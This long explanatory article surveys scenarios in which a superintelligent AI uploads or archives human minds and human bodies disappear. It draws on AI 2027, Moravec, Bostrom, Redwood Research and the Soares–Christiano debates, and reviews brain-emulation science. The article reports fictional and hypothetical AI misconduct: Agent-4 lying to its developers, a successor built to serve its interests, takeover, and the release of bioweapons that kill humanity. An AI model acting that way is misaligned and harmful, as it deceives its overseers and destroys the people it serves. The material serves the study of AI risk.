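# Superintelligent AI, Digital Copies of Human Minds, and the End of Human Bodies

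## The scenario and its main versions

Several researchers and writers have described a future in which a very capable artificial intelligence records human minds as software, and human bodies then cease to exist. They disagree about whether anyone would have to die for this to happen and whether it would be a disaster. One widely read version comes at the end of *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a forecast written as a story about a fictional American company, OpenBrain, over the next few years of AI development. The story has two endings, a "slowdown" in which people keep control of the technology and a "race" in which they lose it.

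The race ending begins in late 2027. OpenBrain's researchers find that their newest system, Agent-4, has been lying to them about its research, but the company continues because a Chinese rival is only a few months behind. Agent-4 designs its successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4's interests. Agent-5 becomes a trusted adviser to the American government, then enters the military and the wider economy. In 2029 it merges with its Chinese counterpart into a single system, Consensus-1. Life for most people is very good by then. They receive a luxurious basic income, medicine can cure most diseases, and robots do the construction in special economic zones exempt from ordinary regulation.

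By early 2030 the robots have filled the zones and large parts of the ocean, and the only room left is where people live. Consensus-1 builds around them for about three months. In mid-2030 it releases a dozen quietly spreading biological weapons in major cities, waits until they have infected almost everyone, and triggers them with a chemical spray. Most people die within hours, and drones kill the few survivors. Robots then scan the victims' brains, "placing copies in memory for future study or revival". A footnote reads, "Arguably this means only a few people actually died. Arguably."

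The story ends before anyone is revived. By 2035 datacentres, laboratories and particle colliders cover the Earth, and people survive, if at all, only as brain scans in a memory bank that also holds the genomes of plants and animals. The AI has also bioengineered creatures with human-like bodies to sit in office-like rooms and approve of everything they see, which satisfies some of Agent-4's drives.

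The scans take up only two sentences and a footnote in the ending of AI 2027. Kokotajlo and his co-authors leave them out of their own short summary, in which the bioweapon kills "all humans." They offered the whole story as a best guess at one of many possible futures. In November 2025 they added a note to the introduction to clarify that 2027 had been their single most likely year for artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people), and that their median estimates were somewhat later.

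### Terms

A superintelligence is an AI that greatly exceeds human ability in almost every intellectual field. A misaligned AI pursues goals its developers did not intend, and an AI takeover happens when misaligned AIs gain effectively all power over the human world. Ryan Greenblatt, who works on AI safety, uses a narrower definition of takeover in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025). He excludes cases where AIs acquire their power through deals with humans that the AIs largely honour, and cases where emulated human minds hold an appreciable share of the power. A world governed by emulated human minds would therefore not count as an AI takeover under his definition, even if no living human bodies remained.

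A whole brain emulation is software that reproduces the working of a particular brain closely enough to behave as that brain did. An upload is a whole brain emulation of a particular person, and the word can also mean the act of making one. Destructive scanning records a brain's structure in a way that destroys the brain, such as slicing it for microscopy. Whether scanning is destructive matters little in the race ending, where robots scan corpses, but it determines whether a living volunteer still has a living body afterward.

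A stored copy is a brain scan kept as data and not run, so it thinks and feels nothing. A running copy is an upload that a computer is executing, so it behaves and may have experiences. The same file can be stored for a thousand years and then run. Much of the disagreement over how bad these futures are arises because some writers have stored copies in mind and others have running ones.

### How the versions differ

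Most versions can be sorted by whether the copies are stored or run, whether the people consented, and whether the AI removed the bodies or let them disappear. In the race ending, the AI stores the copies without anyone's consent and kills the people itself.

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, had described a much gentler version decades earlier. *After Life* (Moravec, 1989), an article adapted from his book *Mind Children* (1988), describes a robot surgeon operating on the brain of a conscious, willing patient. Using microscopic instruments on its hand, the surgeon measures the top few millimetres of the brain and writes a program that models that layer. The patient can press a button that temporarily replaces the tissue's signals with the program's. If pressing it makes no difference to how anything feels, the surgeon makes the substitution permanent, cuts away the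 redundant tissue and moves down to the next layer. Once the skull is empty, the body goes into spasms and dies, and the patient wakes up in a new robot body.

Stored copies also appear in this version, as backups. The patient can keep a copy of their mind on something like magnetic tape. If the robot body is destroyed, another computer can load the tape, and the patient loses only what happened since the recording.

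Consent is less clear in Moravec's next version, *Pigs in Cyberspace* (1992), because people choose every step but do so under economic pressure. They spend more and more of their time operating distant robots or living in virtual worlds. They let their muscles and senses deteriorate, and when their brains begin to fail, they replace them bit by bit with electronics. Nobody attacks them, but once they are software, they have to earn their memory and computing time in a market where they compete with AIs that never had bodies. Moravec estimated that a human brain-equivalent would fit in fewer than 10<sup>15</sup> bits, and that adding a simulated body and surroundings would bring the total to about 10<sup>18</sup>, a thousandfold overhead that the AIs don't have. So the uploads first drop the simulated body, then buy replacement parts for their own thinking, until the result "could in no sense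 be considered any longer human".

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom described a case in which the copies run but people never consented to being uploaded. An AI given the goal of making people happy might upload everyone, give the uploads the digital equivalent of a drug, and replay a minute of the resulting bliss forever. Bostrom used the term "perverse instantiation" for this kind of failure, in which an AI satisfies the wording of its goal in a way its makers would have hated. He was illustrating how goals go wrong, not forecasting this outcome.

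In Greenblatt's version, an AI has already taken over, and either it cares very slightly about people or another party pays it to keep them alive. By default, its industry would kill everyone as a side effect, perhaps by boiling the oceans. The AI could keep people alive in a shelter. According to Redwood Research's notes, it might instead scan their brains and upload them, especially if they would consent, or would consent on reflection. Greenblatt guesses that keeping physical humans alive would take well under a billionth of the resources the AI will eventually control, and that keeping them only as uploads might take about a trillionth.

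He also counts an upload as a death if the person would reject it on reflection, but not if they agreed to it or would be fine with it on reflection. He defines human extinction as every human dying, in this sense, within 300 years of the takeover and because of it. By this count, there could be zero deaths even if no living human bodies remained on the planet. The victims in *AI 2027* would fare worse under this rule than its footnote suggests, because the AI killed them without asking and never ran the scans.

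| Version | Copies | Consent | What happens to the bodies | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Killed, then archived | Stored | No | The AI kills them | Kokotajlo and colleagues, race ending |
| Goal taken too literally | Run | No | They serve no further purpose | Bostrom, the repeated minute of bliss |
| Kept cheaply after a takeover | Run | Yes, at least on reflection | The AI does not pay to shelter them | Redwood Research |
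| Voluntary transfer | Run, with stored backups | Yes | They die in the operation | Moravec, *After Life* |
| Gradual shedding | Run | Yes, then under economic pressure | They wear out and people discard them | Moravec, *Pigs in Cyberspace* |

The rows cannot be neatly ranked from best to worst. Bostrom's uploads might suffer if the AI's idea of happiness were slightly wrong, whereas a stored copy cannot suffer and could later be revived by the same AI or by someone else. A running copy loses that chance of revival if its owner keeps rewriting it.

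### From *Mind Children* to the arguments of 2025

Moravec wanted this future. In *Mind Children* he argued that machines would eventually maintain, reproduce and improve themselves, and that human culture could then continue without human biology. He called this a "genetic takeover". Individual people might join this future by uploading their minds. He also wanted to bring other species along, with dolphins and elephants uploaded and simpler organisms stored as information in data banks. The memory bank at the end of *AI 2027* holds much the same collection, but it is a relic, whereas our successors in Moravec's account consult theirs and build on it.

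Moravec's contemporaries were divided. In "Superhumanism," a 1995 profile for *Wired*, the journalist Charles Platt reported Moravec's belief that machines would make us extinct "in our present form" and that this was the best thing we could hope for. Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, called *Mind Children* as dangerous as *Mein Kampf*. The mathematician Roger Penrose used the word "horrific" twice in a review. Moravec expected laws built into robot-run corporations to keep them serving people, but he agreed when Platt suggested that the arrangement looked unstable. He said a company could go bankrupt and leave its robots unsupervised in space, where they would compete and evolve beyond anyone's control.

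Bostrom's book shifted the emphasis to a superintelligence's goals and how badly a small error in them could end. Bostrom discussed whole brain emulation mainly as one possible route to superintelligence. On that route, uploads come before the dangerous AI, rather than after it as in *AI 2027*.

In the following decade, whether a takeover would kill everyone became a separate dispute. *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023), by Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that an AI indifferent to humanity would destroy all sentient life that originated on Earth. Paul Christiano, another AI alignment researcher, thought this far too confident. In the discussion under the piece, he put the chance that a takeover involves billions of deaths nearer to 50% than to 99%. He reasoned that an AI might gain only between a billionth and a trillionth more resources by killing humans,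 so a very faint preference for leaving people alive could outweigh the gain.

Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky made the strong claim the title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In notes published during the debate over it, Greenblatt guessed that if AI took over, about half of the people then living would die in expectation, with about a 25% chance of literal extinction. He warned that these were "pretty low-effort notes" on a very speculative topic. John Clark Levin replied in 2026 that he expected either relatively few deaths or outright extinction, because people would fight back if an industrial boom were killing them.

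Over these decades, uploading went from being a goal to being a case that is hard to classify. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) sorts futures in which all or almost all humans are killed. Whether a future full of uploads belongs in such a taxonomy depends on whether the uploaded people count as dead.

### The chain of assumptions

For a superintelligence to copy humanity and leave no bodies behind, four things have to be true.

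1. Brains can be copied. A scan can capture enough of a person's brain for a computer to run it as that person.
2. The AI wants copies, for its own reasons or because someone gives it a reason.
3. The AI does not keep the bodies. It kills them, neglects them, or goes along while people give them up.
4. Other AIs help, trade or fail to prevent it.

Some versions assume less. Moravec's patient wants to be copied, so the surgeon's motives hardly matter. *AI 2027* requires only the scanning half of the first premise, because nobody in the story finds out whether the scans would run.

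The second and third premises are hard to reconcile. On Greenblatt's figures, living people and uploads would both require very few resources compared with what the AI stands to gain, so an AI that keeps copies could very probably keep the originals too. Anyone who expects copies and no bodies needs to explain why the AI would care only about the information in people. Curiosity, a hope of selling the scans later, or extreme haste might explain it, but a general fondness for humans would not.

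Even if all four premises hold, two questions of value remain open, namely whether the copies are conscious and whether they are us. The first applies only to running copies, since a stored copy by definition has no experiences. Even a fully conscious running copy could be a new person who remembers the life of a dead one. Moravec designed his operation to make that interpretation seem strained, by keeping the patient awake throughout and letting them compare before and after at the press of a button. The victims in *AI 2027* have no such continuity, because they are already dead when the robots reach them and any revival would start from a scan of a corpse.

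## What copying a human brain would take

Making a running copy of a person would take six steps: preserve the brain, image it, trace the wiring in the images, work out how each cell and synapse behaves, run the resulting model on a computer, and check the model against the person. The robots in *AI 2027* get about as far as the second step. No research group has convincingly finished all six for any animal, not even a worm with 300 neurons.

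The last step requires an emulation, which Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) distinguish from a simulation in *Whole Brain Emulation*, a roadmap whose definitions researchers still use. A simulation reproduces a system's outward results, while an emulation also reproduces the internal causes of those results at some chosen level of detail. Sandberg and Bostrom suppose that engineers could build an emulation without understanding how a brain produces thought. The engineers would need a full list of the brain's parts and connections, and the rules for how each part changes from moment to moment.

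### The six steps

A brain without blood flow starts to break down, and no later step can restore a synapse that has decayed, so a technician first treats the brain with a chemical fixative that locks its molecules in place. One method for whole brains, aldehyde-stabilized cryopreservation, combines the fixative with deep cooling. According to *What are memories made of?* (Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie, 2025), this method keeps the cells' connections and probably leaves most proteins, fats and nucleic acids where they were. It also stops all electrical activity, but that may not matter for memory. Surgeons sometimes cool patients until their circulation stops and their brains fall electrically silent, and long-term memories can survive this.

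Imaging a brain in enough detail to copy it destroys the brain. In the standard method, a machine cuts it into slices tens of nanometres thick (a nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre) and an electron microscope photographs each one. Scanners that leave the brain intact are far too coarse. Functional MRI, for example, averages over hundreds of thousands of neurons.

Electron microscopes show the shapes of cells well but reveal little about which transmitter chemicals a cell uses or which receptors and ion channels it has (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, 2025). Expansion microscopy, in which researchers swell the tissue until a light microscope can resolve synapses, keeps some of that molecular information, but nobody has tried it on anything close to the scale of a human brain. With either method, a ruined slice leaves a gap in every fibre that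 ran through it.

Software then follows each neuron from slice to slice. It sometimes treats one cell as several or two cells as one, so the resulting map misses some connections and includes false ones. People correct these mistakes by hand, and can do so later if the images are kept. In the largest sample of human cortex so far, experts spent more than 3.5 hours on each neuron. At that rate, the brain's 86 billion neurons would take about 150 million working years.

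Nobody yet knows how to do the fourth step. A wiring diagram shows which cells connect, but an emulation also needs to include whether each connection excites or inhibits the receiving cell, how strongly and quickly it does so, and how experience changes it. With the wrong values, the model would behave like a different person or fail to behave coherently at all, even if its wiring were correct.

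Running a model the size of a human brain is closer to current abilities. Zanichelli and colleagues report that Lu and colleagues simulated 86 billion simplified neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses on about 14,000 graphics processors. The simulation ran 65 to 119 times slower than real time. The team set the connections using probabilities estimated from MRI, so the network matched a human brain in size but didn't copy any particular person's brain. If a computer is too slow, the copy loses only time, though running it also uses energy.

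For the final check, Sandberg and Bostrom distinguish a "species generic" emulation, which has the full human range of behaviour and learning, from an "individual" one, which keeps most of a particular person's memories and skills. A model could meet the first standard but not the second. This would be hard to notice after destructive scanning, because the original person would no longer be there for comparison and testers would have to rely on friends, recordings and documents. Both papers set aside whether such a model would feel anything.

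### How much detail is enough

Sandberg and Bostrom list eleven levels at which somemight model a brain and roughly estimate what a copy of a human brain would need at each. Each level from 5 to 9 includes everything in the level above it in the table. The estimates of computing power are in FLOPS, or arithmetic operations per second, for a copy running at normal human speed.

| Level | What the model represents | Memory (terabytes) | Computing (FLOPS) |
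|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | High-level modules, as in classic AI | No estimate | No estimate |
| 2 | Brain regions and the links between them | 0.00003 | No estimate |
| 3 | Groups of neurons, with averaged activity | 50 | 10<sup>15</sup> |
| 4 | Single neurons that fire, and their synapses | 8,000 | 10<sup>18</sup> |
| 5 | Ion channels, currents and voltages | 10,000 | 10<sup>22</sup> |
| 6 | Concentrations of transmitters and metabolites | 10<sup>6</sup> | 10<sup>25</sup> |
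| 7 | Proteins and gene expression | 10<sup>7</sup> | 10<sup>26</sup> |
| 8 | States of protein complexes | 10<sup>8</sup> | 10<sup>27</sup> |
| 9 | Where those complexes sit in the cell | 10<sup>9</sup> | 10<sup>30</sup> |
| 10 | Every individual molecule | 3.1 × 10<sup>14</sup> | 10<sup>43</sup> |
| 11 | Quantum interactions | No estimate | No estimate |

Level 5 copies need only a quarter more memory than level 4 copies, but ten thousand times as much computing. An AI that was unsure how much detail mattered could therefore store level 5 copies with little extra memory and leave the computing needed to run them for later. Moravec's estimate of the size of a mind belongs at level 3, where the roadmap places his figures.

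Sandberg and Bostrom accept that whole brain emulation is infeasible unless brains have scale separation, the roadmap's term for a cut-off below which an emulation can ignore the details. Someone can emulate a computer by tracking its bits and ignoring the electric currents underneath, because small variations in the currents do not change the bits. Turbulent water has no such cut-off, so predicting it means following even the smallest eddies.

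They informally polled the experts at their 2007 workshop in Oxford, and most expected the cut-off to lie between levels 4 and 6. Two participants were more optimistic, and two thought early emulations might need detail from level 8 or 9. Their agreement is weak evidence because the group was small and had come to a workshop on brain emulation.

In the roadmap, Sandberg and Bostrom also estimated when a million dollars would buy enough computing power for each level. Their estimates were 2019 or 2042 for level 4 and 2033 or 2068 for level 5, depending on which price trend continued. They concluded that human emulation could be possible before mid-century if level 5 was enough. They thought the most likely obstacles were computing power and money for scanning facilities, and saw nothing to stop anyone from trying to emulate an invertebrate immediately. Seventeen years later, Zanichelli and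 colleagues identified a more basic problem, a lack of data for the models, especially data on structure and activity from the same animal.

### Forty years with the worm's wiring diagram

In 1986, after 15 years of work, White and colleagues published the wiring diagram, or connectome, of the roundworm *C. elegans*, which is about a millimetre long. They pieced it together from several worms and found roughly 5,000 chemical synapses and 600 gap junctions, which are direct electrical links between cells. Other groups have since mapped about ten more worms. No one has yet emulated the worm, which suggests that a wiring diagram is still far from an emulation.

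Nobody has, partly because the worm's neurons also communicate outside the wiring. Its genes encode more than 300 neuropeptides, small signalling molecules that can drift between cells with no synapse connecting them. In a 2023 experiment that Zanichelli and colleagues describe, Randi and colleagues used light to switch on neurons in the worm's head and watched how the rest responded, covering 23,433 pairs of cells. The signals often took routes that nobody would have predicted from the wiring diagram.

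The diagram also leaves out most of the cells' electrical properties. Researchers have directly measured only a few of the worm's ion channels and have used values from other species for the rest. Up to 40 to 50 percent of synaptic connections can vary between genetically identical worms of the same age, so a composite diagram does not match any individual worm.

OpenWorm, a volunteer project that began in 2011, has a simulated worm that can crawl. Its simulated neurons drive the body, but the body does not yet send sensations back to them. BAAIWorm, which Zhao and colleagues introduced in 2024, adds this feedback, and its virtual worm zigzags as it follows a chemical trail. It models 136 of the worm's 300 neurons, and its makers adjusted the synapses until the network's activity resembled recordings from real worms. That is a reasonable way to build a model, but the activity could match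 even if the synapses differ from those in a real worm.

Simeon and colleagues trained neural networks on recordings from 284 worms, without modeling the worms' biology. Their models can predict a worm's neural activity for up to about 20 seconds. Extending this to around two minutes would take recordings from roughly 8,400 worms. No one has published a large dataset that covers 90 percent of the worm's neurons at once.

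### Flies, mice and a piece of human cortex

The adult fruit fly has about 140,000 neurons. In 2024, a large collaboration that included Dorkenwald and Schlegel published a complete connectome of one female's brain. According to *On human nanoscale synaptome*, an earlier team had imaged a whole fly brain in 7,050 slices, producing about 106 terabytes of data. In September 2026, Januszewski and Jain announced in *A connectomics milestone* that a complete map of a male's brain and central nervous system had been published. They called it the largest brain map to date.

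Models built on the female fly connectome can predict which neurons respond during feeding and grooming. These predictions depend on assumptions about which transmitters the cells use and how strong the synapses are. As of the 2025 report, no fly-brain model had reproduced even the normal resting activity of every neuron.

In March 2026, the startup Eon Systems said it had connected a complete emulation of a fly's brain, with more than 125,000 neurons and 50 million synapses, to a simulated body, according to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*. A video showed a virtual fly walking around a sandpit looking for banana and stopping to groom itself, beside a display of flickering neurons. Posts calling this a fly upload spread widely.

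Specialists objected within weeks. Kenneth Hayworth, who heads the Brain Preservation Foundation, asked to see a publication with good evidence. He had been a private adviser to Eon and had told the company not to announce an upload without one, according to Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?*. He was therefore not fully independent, though his tie to Eon would have given him a reason to support the claim. Carboncopies' *The risk of "Science by Press Release" in the brain emulation community* called for agreed definitions and tests before anyone makes such announcements, and Preserving Hope's *No, we haven’t uploaded a fly yet* rejected the label "upload". A video of walking and grooming cannot settle the matter, because most flies do both and a simulation can look the same as an emulation from outside. Better evidence would be an upload that reproduced a habit one particular fly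 had learned and others had not.

Researchers have mapped only fragments of mammal brains. The MICrONS consortium imaged a cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex, about 0.2 percent of its brain, containing roughly 120,000 neurons and 523 million software-detected synapses. Before killing the mouse, the team recorded the activity of about 75,000 of its neurons over nearly 20 hours. Few other projects have both structure and activity from the same animal, which the fourth step needs. Proofreaders have so far corrected the reconstructions of only a small fraction of the neurons.

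The largest comparable human sample is also about a cubic millimetre, from the temporal cortex of a patient who had surgery for epilepsy. Shapson-Coe and colleagues published it in 2024. Their software identified about 16,000 cells and 150 million synapses, but only 104 cells in the first release had been proofread. There are no recordings of the cells' activity.

### What neuroscientists think a preserved brain still holds

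All of this assumes that a dead, fixed brain still contains what made the person who they were. In *Is plasticity of synapses the mechanism of long-term memory storage?*, Abraham, Jones and Glanzman (2019) found that the great majority of studies support a role for synapses in storing memories, but that the evidence was not yet conclusive. Zeleznikow-Johnston and his co-authors surveyed neuroscientists on the question in late 2024. They emailed several hundred researchers who study the physical traces of memory and about 4,000 neuroscientists from a computational conference, offering gift cards worth $75 or $20. Of the 312 people who replied, 33 were from the memory group.

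Seventy percent of respondents agreed that long-term memories consist mainly of lasting changes in connections and synaptic strengths. Forty-six percent agreed that someone with ideal tools could read even one specific memory from a static map of a brain, and 32 percent disagreed. Many thought this would also require recordings of brain activity.

The researchers then asked people to estimate probabilities, assuming that the preservation had gone perfectly. The median estimate that a preserved brain would keep enough information to decode at least some memories was 41 percent, but few people gave answers near that number. Most answers clustered around 75 percent or 10 percent. The median estimate that an emulation would reproduce an animal's long-term memories was 40 percent if scientists had only the structure of that animal's brain and recordings from other members of its species. It rose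 to 62 percent if they had also recorded the animal's own cells. The lower figure would apply to most people killed in a takeover.

The median respondent expected the first emulation of a worm around 2045, a mouse around 2065 and a human around 2125, with a one-in-ten chance of a human emulation by 2075. Only 12 percent of the memory researchers and 7 percent of the others responded, and those who did may have found the subject more plausible than their colleagues did. The memory researchers gave a lower median estimate for decoding memories, 30 percent against 50 percent, but so few of them responded that the difference could be due to chance.

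### Eight billion brains

Imaging the human sample produced about 1.4 petabytes, or 1.4 million gigabytes, for one cubic millimetre. A whole brain is about 1.2 million cubic millimetres, so with the same method the images alone would take up around 1.7 × 10<sup>21</sup> bytes, enough to fill 84 million 20-terabyte hard drives. Other estimates are close. Zanichelli and colleagues give 2 to 2.8 × 10<sup>21</sup> bytes at slightly different settings, and *A Brief History of Simulation Neuroscience* gives about 2 × 10<sup>21</sup>.

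For eight billion people, the total is about 1.3 × 10<sup>31</sup> bytes if the AI keeps every image, which it might not need to do. The table compares this with two options that need less storage, based on the best compression Zanichelli and colleagues report and the roadmap's figures for finished models.

| What the AI keeps | One brain (bytes) | Eight billion brains (bytes) |
|---|---|---|
| All the images | 1.7 × 10<sup>21</sup> | 1.3 × 10<sup>31</sup> |
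| The images, compressed 128 times | 1.3 × 10<sup>19</sup> | 1.1 × 10<sup>29</sup> |
| A level 6 model | 10<sup>18</sup> | 8 × 10<sup>27</sup> |
| A level 4 model | 8 × 10<sup>15</sup> | 6.4 × 10<sup>25</sup> |

A level 4 model takes up about 1/200,000 of the space of the images it is built from. But once the AI deletes the images, it loses any detail it wrongly judged irrelevant. A cautious AI might do better to keep the brains themselves. Eight billion brains, packed together, would fill a cube a little over 200 metres on each side. Chemically fixed tissue also lasts, so the AI could wait for better microscopes before scanning it.

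Copying a human brain would probably have to wait, because imaging one within ten years at current speeds would take about 30,000 electron microscopes. The robots in *AI 2027* have about five years to image everyone's brain, which would take nearly 500 trillion of today's microscopes.

X-ray imaging is faster than electron microscopy but shows less detail. A collaboration of about ten X-ray facilities has reached one cubic millimetre per minute, which would cover a human brain in a little over two years, and it plans to cut this to about ten weeks. Its images are too coarse to show individual synapses, but its speed suggests that today's electron microscopes are far from the limit on how fast a machine could scan a brain.

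### Scanning people after death

Preservation is much harder in *AI 2027*, because the robots reach people only after death. Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues warn that even bodies donated to science usually go some time without blood flow before preservation begins, which can kill cells and destroy synapses. Brain cells stop working within minutes of losing oxygen, but their structure breaks down more slowly, especially in the cold. A brain reached soon after death might therefore still be largely readable, while one left for days in a warm room would be in much worse condition.

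The story does not say how quickly the robots arrive. If preserving a brain takes one robot an hour, preserving eight billion within a day would take more than 330 million robots, already in place in every city and village. An AI that has filled the oceans with machinery may be able to do this, but it would have to prepare in advance.

An AI that wanted the best possible copies would be unlikely to kill everyone at once and scan what remains. It would bring living people to the equipment and start the fixative while their blood was still flowing, or at least arrange for them to die nearby. Killing everyone first makes more sense if a rough archive is good enough. The AI's two purposes, study and revival, need scans of very different quality. It could learn a great deal about how human brains work from millions of damaged ones, but reviving a particular person depends on how much of that person's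 own brain survived.

### Imitating people from their records

An AI might try to copy a person from what they wrote, said and did rather than from their brain. Zanichelli and colleagues give the example of a language model trained on somebody's diary. It could reproduce the writer's style and opinions convincingly, but it would probably make up an answer if asked about a childhood event the diary never mentioned. An emulation of the writer would either remember the event or report that it did not.

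A lifetime of messages, photographs and video would contain far more than a diary, but many different brains could still have produced the same record. If a person never told anyone about something, and never acted on it in a way that anyone recorded, the AI would have no evidence of it. Some people have left almost no records.

Such an imitation could still pass a personalized Turing test, in which people who know the original cannot tell whether the original or the copy is answering. This is one of the highest success criteria in the 2008 roadmap. An excellent imitation might fool a person's family without reproducing anything about how their brain worked, so it would not be an upload under the definitions used here. Making an imitation requires no surgery or deaths, so it gives an AI no reason to get rid of anyone's body.

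Records would be more useful alongside a scan. If the scan left some properties of the synapses uncertain, the AI could try different values and reject those that made the model behave unlike the person. It could also hold some records back for the final check.

### What a superintelligence could and could not speed up

Much of the obstacle now is labour and money. The cost of reconstructing a neuron has fallen from an estimated $16,500 for the original worm to about $100 in recent work on zebrafish larvae. Even at $100 each, reconstructing the neurons of one human brain would cost $8.6 trillion. AI has already helped lower these costs, and newer tracing software makes about a tenth as many of certain important errors as earlier methods. A superintelligence with its own factories could build the microscopes and would not need people to proofread the tracings.

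A superintelligence might also solve the fourth step. Zanichelli and colleagues recommend learning how structure determines behaviour in small animals, where researchers can record almost every neuron and then map the same animal's brain, and applying the findings to larger brains. A superintelligence could run far more of these experiments than today's field, which they estimate has fewer than 500 people working directly on brain emulation. The survey question about dates did not include an assumption of such help, so the median answer of 2125 is a poor guide to how long the work would take after a takeover.

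Recording every neuron in a living human is more doubtful, and Zanichelli and colleagues expect that it will never be possible. They may be underestimating what very advanced machines could do inside a skull, but such recording wouldn't help copy people who are already dead. The most detailed levels in the roadmap also run into physical limits. Sandberg and Bostrom suspect that quantum limits on scanning would be the main barrier at level 11, and a single copy at level 10 would need 10<sup>25</sup> times the computing power of one at level 4.

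An emulation may not need to be exact in every respect. Brains are noisy and probably chaotic, so even a very accurate emulation would soon diverge from what the original would have done. The roadmap allows for this as long as the copy stays within the range of what the person might have done under the same level of noise.

Lost information is a more serious problem. When a synapse has decayed, a superintelligence can estimate its original state from the surrounding tissue and millions of other brains, and these estimates might be very good on average. But a revived person could still wake up with a childhood memory that the AI had filled in. The memory would feel as real to them as any other, and the people who could have corrected it might also be in the archive.

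## Why a superintelligence might keep copies of people

An AI that could copy eight billion brains would still need a reason to do it. An AI with no interest in people would have none, and Soares had this kind of AI in mind when he wrote *But why would the AI kill us?* Other AIs might care about people slightly, be carrying out a badly worded goal, or want the information in people's brains. Each motive would lead an AI to keep something different.

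### Slight concern for people

Near the end of his post, Soares considers a reader who expects an AI to care about people at least a tiny bit. He replies that the AI would have to keep caring after it became extremely capable and had thought through its values, and that building such an AI is almost as hard as solving the whole alignment problem. He doesn't argue this at length. Christiano commented that Soares had skipped the main point of disagreement, because an AI would gain so little by killing people that even a faint preference either way could decide whether it does.

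Christiano drew his evidence from human behaviour. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and he thought most societies would be willing to spend much more than that on all sorts of causes, including treating fictional characters well and respecting gods they are fairly sure don't exist. He suspected that most minds have messy preferences, and that an AI could come to care a little about the civilisation that made it in many ways. He knew of no concrete example of an intelligent system that would reliably not care.

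The two men argued at greater length under another post by Soares, *Cosmopolitan values don't come free* (2023), where Christiano explained more exactly what he meant by kindness. He meant a tiny amount of care for whatever weak creatures happen to exist, like that of a person who tries to work out what actual cows want and avoids doing anything to them that they would find perverse. Someone who only likes the look of cows might instead replace them with better cow-shaped objects.

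An AI with that attitude would probably leave most people in their bodies, because most people want to stay in them, and would upload the volunteers. An AI that merely liked having humans around could be satisfied with copies.

Yudkowsky thought AIs would almost certainly lack this kindness. As Christiano summarised him, people are kind because of a combination of accidents: our ancestors needed to trade favours, couldn't keep exact accounts of them, lived mostly among allies and used empathy to predict one another. Christiano replied that if ten separate things each add some kindness, it is probably more likely to arise than Yudkowsky thought. AIs might become kind because they learn by imitating people and their developers then train them to seem kind. Both men were generalising from one species, which is weak evidence for either conclusion.

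Soares accepted part of this. In the discussion under *But why would the AI kill us?* he called it moderately likely that an AI would care a tiny bit about something like humans. But he expected the result to be an "optimized" facsimile of humanity, which he counts as killing us. He compared this to people with enough power to preserve nature, who might also want to end the suffering of wild animals and would then preserve a version of nature tuned to human tastes. He and Yudkowsky return to the comparison in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, from If Anyone Builds It, an online supplement to their book. They argue that even committed conservationists might remove mosquitoes that kill children, and that an AI that wanted to preserve humans would probably want to make changes too.

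Oliver Habryka, who also took part in the 2023 argument, offered an example of such an edit, which he called very speculative. A language model's ideal human might be a mind far better than ours at producing internet text. Soares describes a bleaker outcome in a parable reprinted in *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, from *If Anyone Builds It*. An AI fills galaxies with puppet shows in which vaguely human-shaped figures go through motions that satisfy drives left over from its training, and nobody is watching. Neither the people who once lived on Earth nor digital copies of them have any part in this.

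Christiano thought that anyone trying to help creatures who can talk would ask them about the plan and try something else if they hated it. Soares answered that creatures with inconsistent wishes might agree to every step and still reach an outcome they would never have chosen, much like Moravec's uploads, who sell their simulated bodies and then parts of their minds. Christiano's argument is convincing for changes that people would refuse outright, but it barely addresses changes they would accept one at a time. By the end, Soares thought it somewhat more likely than he had at first that an AI would keep existing people and warp them rather than kill them.

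Running copies are the most vulnerable to distortion. Changing a living brain takes surgery or drugs, but an AI could pause a running copy, rewrite part of it and restart it without the copy noticing. A stored copy stays the same unless the AI changes the file.

Uploads could also fare badly even if the AI never edited them. If Anyone Builds It lists ways an AI might misread a wish for "free people getting what they want". In one, the AI decides it can't spare much matter, so it digitises everyone's brain, puts the copies in a simulated world and leaves them alone. The first few to master the simulation then rule the others until the stars die out. Yudkowsky and Soares offer this as an illustration and expect the real outcome to be stranger.

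An AI that cared slightly about people might also be slightly cruel. One commenter on *Cosmopolitan values don't come free* asked why an AI with a trace of human kindness wouldn't also have a trace of our enjoyment of power, or of watching enemies suffer. The commenter thought they might prefer to be killed. Christiano agreed that an AI could easily care about people in ways they would hate. He had been arguing only against the idea that it wouldn't care at all.

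### Whether slight concern would buy anything

In 2025, Greenblatt and several commenters on his notes for Redwood Research debated whether an AI that cared slightly about people would devote any resources to them. Greenblatt had assumed that it would set aside between a billionth and a trillionth of its resources. One commenter called this a fallacy, arguing that a billionth of everything an AI could reach might be an entire galaxy, with a hundred billion stars, and that the AI would have to give up whatever else it could do with them.

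The commenter compared the AI to someone shopping for fruit who values peaches at $5 and apples at $0.05. If the two cost the same, the shopper spends the whole budget on peaches, however large it is, rather than putting 1 percent towards apples. The shopper buys apples only if they get tired of peaches or want variety. Even then, a shopper who ranks apples tenth might buy only their five favourite fruits.

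Whether an AI spends anything on people can depend on whether each further unit of spending is worth less to it than the last. Say the AI has resources *R*, spends *x* on people and spends the rest on what it likes best. If every unit of spending is worth as much as the one before, the total value might be 5(*R* − *x*) + 0.05*x*. The best choice of *x* is then zero, however large *R* is. If each further unit is worth less than the last, the value might instead be 5 log(*R* − *x*) + 0.05 log *x*. The AI places the same small weight on people as before, but the best choice of *x* is now about 1 percent of *R* for any *R*, which would be extremely generous.

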